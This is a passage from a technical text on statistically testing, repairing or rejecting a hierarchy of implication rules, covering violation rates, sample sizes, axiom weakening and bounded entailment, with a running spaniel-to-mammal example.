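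Bansal and colleagues tried combining two methods. Their program first drew attribute sets uniformly. When a full round revealed no more missing rules, it repeated the round with sets drawn by frequency, and accepted the result only if that round revealed none either. The table compares the number of rules that each approach found with closure disagreement as the criterion:

| Data | Uniform | By frequency | Both | All rules in the canonical basis |
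|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 48 | 20,882 | 19,111 | 71,787 |
| Artificial table with 25 attributes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The combination found slightly fewer rules than frequency-based drawing on the census data, but it avoided the complete failure on the artificial table.

To draw sets by frequency, the program picks an item with probability proportional to the number of subsets of its attributes, then picks one of those subsets at random. To reflect actual use, the program can instead pick items as they occur and then draw a random subset of each item's labels. A cocker spaniel is then as likely to be picked as a rock. The draw may be {S} alone, which tests what conclusions the rules would give from that label.

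Someone who wants a hierarchy to work for both common and rare items can require it to pass several of these tests, each with its own sample. Requiring a single version of the hierarchy to pass them all doesn't call for a stricter confidence level, for the same reason that requiring every base rule to pass doesn't. With a balanced sample, setting a limit for each label is also better than setting one for the average. The 11% average in the table combines violation rates of 51% for spaniels, 5% for dogs and at most 1% for each of the other three labels.

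## Deciding whether to reject, repair or restrict the hierarchy

On the same items, a hierarchy can pass tests of its single rules and fail a test of the whole, or the reverse. Suppose each rule may have a conditional violation rate of at most 2%, the whole hierarchy may have a violation rate of at most 1%, and the samples are large enough to ignore sampling error. Each hierarchy below applies to a collection of 10,000 items and has a serious fault that at least one of these tests misses.

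| Hierarchy | Single rules | Whole hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty rules, each with ten exceptions among 1,000 premise items; no item breaks two rules | All pass at 1% | Fails at 6% |
| The running example, but with 30 of the 100 spaniels breaking r1 | r1 fails at 30% | Passes at 0.8% or less |
| The running example with 51 failing spaniels | All pass at 1% | Passes at 0.51% |

In the hierarchy with sixty rules, 600 different items each break one rule. If the same ten items broke all sixty rules instead, the whole-hierarchy rate would be only 0.1%, and the cause might be ten corrupted images. Comparing the total number of exceptions with the number of items that break any rule shows how much the exceptions overlap.

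When r1 fails for 30 spaniels, the violations are in one category that is too small to affect the overall figure. The 51 failing spaniels are harder to find because most are exceptions to broad rules about dogs and furred vertebrates. Finding them requires counting violations separately for each label or testing S → M directly.

### Arguments for judging rules separately

When a rule fails its own test, the expert knows which statement to reconsider. The whole-hierarchy test can also identify faulty rules, because a program can list the base rules that each failing item breaks. But a random sample of 299 items contains only about three spaniels. Even if r1 failed for 30% of spaniels, the sample would contain about one exception, too few to distinguish a bad rule from chance. Separate tests find faults in rare categories because they collect enough items for each premise.

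Judging rules separately also avoids discarding good rules along with bad ones. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) discusses the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every statement in a book but also expects the book to contain a mistake. If conclusions are 99.9% probable on average, someone who draws more than 1,000 of them should expect at least one to be wrong. An author who rejected every statement because they are probably not all true would have no beliefs left about the book's subject. Similarly, when a set of sixty rules fails a test, the failure does not discredit every rule in the set.

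The difficulty comes when someone combines the rules. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Kyburg (2013) argues that accepting each premise of an argument does not oblige anyone to accept its conclusion unless they are also willing to accept all the premises together. Kyburg illustrates this in *The Logic of Risky Knowledge* with an urn of 100 balls, one of them black. Each of two draws with replacement has a 99% chance of avoiding the black ball, but the chance that both do is 98.01%. Someone who accepts any statement that is at least 99% likely would therefore accept each prediction separately but not the two together.

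This objection doesn't justify rejecting all sixty rules either. Faults outside a derivation don't affect it, so a derivation can stay within its error budget even if the hierarchy as a whole fails.

### Arguments for judging the hierarchy as a whole

People who use a hierarchy mostly see closures. Someone who enters "spaniel" gets "dog", "furred", "vertebrate" and "mammal" at once, and may never look at the rules. This is a reason to test the closures of the labels that people will enter, rather than rely on the violation rate for the whole hierarchy. That rate is an average over all items, most of which are not spaniels. Adding 10,000 rocks to the collection would halve it without improving any closure.

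A whole-structure test also gives the same result for any two equivalent sets of rules, whereas splitting r2 can turn a failure into two passes. Per-rule tests can avoid this problem by always using the canonical basis, which standardizes the wording, but only until someone repairs the hierarchy. Suppose the expert restricts r3 to dogs, so that it becomes D,F,V → M. The canonical basis then has two rules instead of three, and the rule for dogs becomes D → F,V,M. Only ten dogs break r2, but up to 50 could break the new rule. Repairing one rule has changed the test of another, so the repaired basis needs testing again.

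### Matching the test to the claim

The choice of criterion depends on what someone wants to claim about the model. The whole-hierarchy violation rate directly tests the claim that at least 99% of items fit this hierarchy. The running example supports this claim, because 51 violations among 10,000 random items give an upper bound of 0.64% on that rate. The claim summarises typical behaviour, so it remains true even if all 51 items are spaniels.

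A guarantee about spaniels requires testing S → D,F,V,M on spaniels, and no result for items in general can replace that.

The claim that the model has no further categories is much harder to support. An item with a combination of labels that the rules exclude is evidence of a missing category, especially if similar items produce the same combination. Finding no such item in a random sample only limits how common missing categories can be. A sample needs about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of including a category that makes up one in 10,000. No sample can reveal a category that depends on an attribute missing from the table, such as "hairless".

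The claim that every category in the hierarchy is real requires the closure test, because missing rules cause no violations.

### A decision procedure

The following procedure fixes the limits before anyone counts violations:

1. Write down the claim, the labels that people will enter and the kind of collection they will use.
2. Estimate the costs of accepting a bad hierarchy and of rejecting a good one. Use them to set the limits and the acceptable risk of each mistake.
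3. Settle the wording of the rules, the permitted repairs and the maximum number of rounds. Set aside separate items for each round.
4. Measure the reading errors. If they are close to the limit, improve the readings before going further.
5. Run the tests that the claim requires.
6. If a test fails, count the violations by rule and by label. Then repair the hierarchy or narrow the claim, and test again on the next round's items.
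7. Accept a claim that passes. If the rounds run out, reject the hierarchy for that purpose.

The error limit should depend on the stakes. Kyburg's *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* points out that if the stakes never exceed about 10 to 1, a probability above 0.9 has the same practical effect as certainty. By the same reasoning, if a wrong label does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, using the label is worthwhile only if it is wrong less than 5% of the time.

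False acceptance of a hierarchy gives users wrong labels, while false rejection wastes the expert's work and leaves users without a helpful description. Suppose S → M may fail for at most 5% of spaniels. Testing 59 spaniels and allowing no violations keeps the risk of false acceptance at 5%, but an implication with a true failure rate of 1% would fail this test 45% of the time. Testing 181 spaniels and allowing up to four violations keeps the risk of false acceptance at 5% and reduces the risk of false rejection to about 4%. The extra 122 spaniels are worth collecting if doing so takes less work than repeating what the expert did.

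### Repairs short of rejection

Each repair gives up something different:

| Repair | Concepts (originally 9) | What "spaniel" still implies | Items needed for new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken r2 to D → V | 13 | D, V | Dogs |
| Replace r2 with D → V,M | 11 | D, V, M | Dogs |
| Restrict r3 to dogs | 10 | D, F, V, M | Dogs that are furred vertebrates |
| Remove the attribute "spaniel" | 8 | Nothing, as the label is gone | None for the overall rate |
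| Keep r3 only as a tendency | 12 | D, F, V | A separate sample for each combined conclusion |

If most of the dogs that break r2 are hairless, the expert may want to weaken r2 by dropping "furred" from its conclusion. That leaves D → V, which no longer leads to "mammal" because r3 requires both "furred" and "vertebrate". Replacing r2 with D → V,M instead keeps the "mammal" label and adds a category for hairless dogs.

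If a repair removes an attribute from a rule's conclusion, the old upper bound on the rule's error rate still holds, but showing that the rate has fallen below a limit requires testing the revised rule on new dogs. If the repair adds "mammal" to the conclusion, that label also needs to be tested on dogs.

A single change may not remove the unwanted conclusion. *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (Baader, Kriegel and colleagues, 2018) proves this for formal descriptions of categories in general. Suppose the expert uses the textbook form of the rules and wants to remove S → F. Changing the rule for spaniels to S → D,V,M is not enough, because spaniels are still dogs and D → F,V,M still makes them furred. The expert has to trace the conclusion again and weaken another rule.

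Baader and colleagues show that repeating the process always eventually succeeds, but one version can take exponentially many rounds. The number of rounds stays small if every weakening removes an attribute from a conclusion. The textbook rules in the running example have eight conclusion attributes in total, so eight rounds are always enough.

Troquard, Confalonieri and colleagues (2017), in *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening*, compared weakening with deletion on ten ontologies, mostly biomedical, with an average of 105 statements each. They added random statements until each ontology contradicted itself, then repaired it both ways, 100 times for each method of choosing the faulty statements. They counted the category relations that only one of the two repaired versions implied, and scored weakening by the share that came from the weakened version, so a score of 0.5 is a tie.

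Choosing statements that recurred in small contradictory sets gave average scores between 0.67 and 0.82, and weakening was significantly better for every ontology. Choosing statements at random gave averages between 0.55 and 0.69, and the advantage of weakening was not always significant. Weakening is therefore most useful after someone has located the fault. The score does not measure whether the extra relations are true, so it is not evidence that a weakened hierarchy would pass a test on held-out items.

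**Adding a condition to a premise.** If the exceptions to r3 are all lizards in furry costumes, restricting the rule to dogs removes them, but cats then no longer get the label "mammal" from the rules. Restricting a rule can't add exceptions, but it can raise the conditional violation rate because the premise covers fewer items. If all 40 exceptions were dogs, the rate would rise from 1% (40 of 4,000 furred vertebrates) to about 4% (40 of the 990 dogs among them). The rate therefore has to be measured again on items that satisfy the narrower premise.

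The expert can examine the 50 or 51 items that break a rule and decide whether any of them form a kind that the rules overlooked. This takes little time in a small example, but rejecting a rule reopens the exploration. For example, if the expert rejects D → F,V, they must then consider D → F and D → V separately. The revised hierarchy then needs new items for its next test.

If the rules about breeds are unreliable, one can keep only the upper levels of the hierarchy (dogs, furred things, vertebrates and mammals) by removing the attribute "spaniel". Deleting only rule r1 would leave "spaniel" in the hierarchy as an unconnected attribute.

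The existing upper bound on the violation rate for the whole hierarchy still applies, but the failing spaniels remain in the dog category. In the collection where 51 spaniels fail, 50 of the 1,000 dogs are not mammals, so users who work only with dogs will still encounter these exceptions.

**Keeping a rule as a tendency.** Instead of deleting r3, one can record that 99% of furred vertebrates are mammals and leave the rule out of the closure procedure. *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2013) describes a system that accepts a statement if its probability is high enough for the decision at hand, but does not combine accepted statements to reach new ones. For example, it directly calculates the probability that two lottery tickets will both lose. For the hierarchy, this would mean measuring S → M on spaniels and D → M on dogs.

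Atserias and colleagues recommend separating exact implications from approximate ones, because the exact ones can still be chained freely. A milder alternative is to allow chaining but attach an error bound to each conclusion. *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (2013) argues that keeping approximate error bounds takes so little extra work that there is hardly any reason to leave them out. For S → M, the bound for spaniels should appear next to the bound for all items.

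### Limiting how far errors spread

One can also leave the rules unchanged and restrict what people conclude from them. Kuželka, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains*, study rules that connect objects, such as "friends of smokers smoke". With such rules, a mistake about one person can spread to friends, then to friends of friends. In one of their examples, a million objects form a chain, only the first is rare, and the rule is that anything linked to a rare object is also rare. The rule fails for only one pair, yet ordinary inference follows the chain and wrongly labels the other 999,999 objects as rare.

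Under k-entailment, a conclusion counts only if it follows from the rules and the known facts about some group of at most k objects, and those facts do not contradict the rules. This limits the chain to k − 1 mistakes, but it does not help with every bad rule. If the rule is that one rare object makes every other object rare, each false conclusion involves only two objects, so 2-entailment still allows all 999,999 mistakes.

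Voting entailment also requires at least γNᵏ⁻ᵃ groups of k objects, and never fewer than one, to support the conclusion. Here N is the number of objects, a is the number of objects the conclusion mentions (one for "Alice smokes"), and the parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much support is necessary.

Kuželka and colleagues prove a limit on the number of false conclusions of a given type for each method. Q is the share of groups of k objects in which all the rules hold:

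- k-entailment: at most (1 − Q)Nᵏkᵃ
- voting entailment: at most (1 − Q)Nᵃkᵃ/γ, provided that γNᵏ⁻ᵃ is at least 1

For conclusions about one object, suppose k is 2, the rules fail in one pair out of 100,000, and γ is 0.01:

| Objects | Most false conclusions under 2-entailment | Supporting pairs needed for voting | Most false conclusions under voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 10 | 2 (0.2%) |
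| 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 100 | 20 (0.2%) |
| 100,000 | no useful limit | 1,000 | 200 (0.2%) |

As a collection grows, the limit for 2-entailment eventually becomes useless, while the limit for voting stays at the same percentage. In return for a limit, k-entailment excludes every conclusion that needs facts about more than k objects, even if it is true. Voting also excludes conclusions with too little support, such as the conclusion that someone smokes because one friend does.

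Neither method protects the failing spaniels. k-entailment limits the number of objects but not the number of steps, and all three steps from "spaniel" to "mammal" concern the same item. With k = 1, the share of groups that break a rule is the whole-hierarchy violation rate, so the limit is again 51 items. Voting adds nothing, because the item is the only possible group. Only the consistency condition helps. If the record shows that a spaniel is not a dog, the item contradicts r1 and nothing follows from its labels. Both methods would be more useful if the hierarchy had attributes that connect items, such as "from the same litter as a spaniel".

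Errors can spread within a single item when rules fill in missing labels. *Simultaneous Learning and Prediction* (Michael, 2014) shows that the error rate of a chain of rules is at most the sum of the rules' individual error rates, provided those rates are measured on completely labelled items. If they are measured on partly labelled items, a chain can be wrong on every item even though each rule alone is rarely wrong. For example, if the records include "furred" and "vertebrate" for cats but not for dogs, tests of r3 cover only cats. When r2 fills in the missing labels for dogs, r3 then applies to 1,000 animals on which nobody has tested it.

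Michael's solution is to apply rules in layers and learn each layer from items that the earlier layers have completed. For a hierarchy elicited from an expert, the equivalent is to test r3 on dogs after r2 has filled in their labels. This keeps more conclusions than banning chaining, but every layer needs a new test.

### When to reject the hierarchy

Rejection makes sense when the violations are spread over many rules. In the example with sixty rules, each rule accounts for only ten of the 600 failing items. Repairing five rules perfectly would lower the whole-hierarchy rate from 6% to 5.5%, and reaching the 1% limit would require repairing 50. Starting the exploration again would probably take less work. The old rules can still serve as questions for the expert, and those that pass their own tests can still be used individually.

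A hierarchy should also be rejected if repairing it does not lower the violation rate on new items. Suppose that rate is 3% in the first round, 2.8% in the second and 3.1% in the third, even though each repair removes all the violations found so far. The repairs are then fitting individual items, and the model's categories may depend on something that the chosen attributes do not describe. Another round of the same repairs probably would not help, but different attributes might.

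Rejection means something different when reading errors are larger than the limit. If missed labels alone can push r3 over a 1% limit, a failed test is no evidence that the expert was wrong. Such readings are not grounds for accepting the hierarchy, and its rules should not be rewritten because of them until a more accurate method has checked the labels.
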